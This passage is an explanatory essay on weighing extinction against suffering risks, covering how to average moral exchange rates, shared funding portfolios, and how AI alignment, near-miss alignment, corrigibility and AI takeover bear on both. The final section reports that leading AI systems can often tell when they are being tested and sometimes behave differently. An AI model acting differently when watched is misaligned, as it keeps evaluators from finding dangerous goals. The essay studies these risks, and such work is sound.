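A funder who can't decide between two values of k might average them. Suppose the funder thinks 1 and 39 are equally likely. With the value of a good future fixed at 1, the suffering future is worth either −1 or −39, which averages to −20. That makes k equal to 20, so the suffering project ranks higher.

But the funder could equally fix the suffering future at −1. The good future is then worth either 1 or 1/39, for an average of about 0.51, which makes k about 1.95, and the extinction project wins. The funder's beliefs are the same in both cases, and the only change is which outcome the two moral views are assumed to value equally.

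Forethought lists both methods among several ways to compare value across moral theories, and notes that philosophers haven't agreed on which to use, or even on whether such comparisons make sense. Some of the methods also let the most extreme theory dominate. For example, a funder who sets the value of the good future at 1 and gives a 1% chance to a k of one million gets an average k of at least 10,000, even if they give the other 99% to small values of k.

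We cannot average k across views if it has no finite value under one of them, as can happen with lexical views and the procreation asymmetry. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher in the symposium, leans towards the asymmetry. He accepts that preventing extinction would save billions of people now alive, but gives priority to the far larger number who may live later and whose lives could go badly.

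Gloor suggests that people with different views could build a shared portfolio instead of taking an average. It would consist mostly of projects that both sides value and leave out those that harm one side without helping the other much more. Each side would get less than it would from its own portfolio, but neither would spend money undoing the other's work. Gloor ranks AI safety and AI policy high among the shared projects.

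### How work on AI alignment affects both risks

In 2017, Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor described superintelligent AI as both a possible cause of suffering risks and a possible cure. An AI indifferent to suffering might create it for the slightest benefit. It could run sentient subprograms because they learned a little faster, or simulate the whole of evolution, including the animals' pain, for research. Rival AIs might threaten to torture minds that the other side cared about. An AI that shared humane values would accept slightly slower programs or rougher simulations to avoid causing suffering. Successful alignment would therefore lower the risks of both extinction and vast suffering.

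Partly aligning an AI with human values could be more dangerous than failing entirely. Gloor later drew attention to near misses, in which an AI's goals come close to human values but differ in some important way. An AI indifferent to minds may have little reason to create them, but one that tries to create as many happy minds as possible, and misunderstands happiness, might fill space with minds that suffer. Enemies of an AI with humane values could also threaten to harm those it cares about. Gloor thinks that most near misses would involve no more suffering than an ordinary unaligned AI, but that the worst could involve far more.

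Suppose, using the earlier made-up numbers, that 5% of AI takeovers lead to suffering futures and that alignment work prevents one percentage point of takeover risk. If 2% of the futures that replace those takeovers are near misses full of suffering and the rest are good, the work is worth 0.01 × (0.98 + 0.03k), which is positive for any k. If 8% are near misses, it is worth 0.01 × (0.92 − 0.03k), which is negative when k exceeds about 31. With k at 1, the funder should support the work in both cases. With k at 39, the decision depends on how the rate of near misses compares with the rate at which takeovers lead to suffering, and nobody has measured either rate.

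Gloor judged that alignment work is roughly neutral or slightly good for preventing suffering if researchers pay little attention to the worst outcomes, and very good if they pay a lot. He recommended that developers not try to capture human values in full in early systems, because a small mistake could then have terrible results. He preferred AI that has limited effects on the world and is corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it, so that researchers have time to notice errors.

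An AI can also do what its owners want and still produce a terrible future. Rendall and colleagues expect states and leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. If a dictator controlled such a system, better alignment would reduce the chance that AI kills everyone but increase the chance that the dictator stays in power permanently. Corrigibility has the same drawback, because a corrigible system would also accept correction from a cruel owner.

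Some projects mainly address one of the two risks. Methods for containing an AI that people can't trust matter most for preventing takeover, while research on digital minds and their legal rights matters most for preventing suffering. Avoiding a race between countries helps with both. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race between the United States and China would encourage both to cut corners on safety and would raise the risks of war and of losing control of AI. They also note that leading AI systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result, so finding a dangerous goal may take more time than a race would allow. A race would also leave little time to find out whether the systems can suffer or to decide who should control them.
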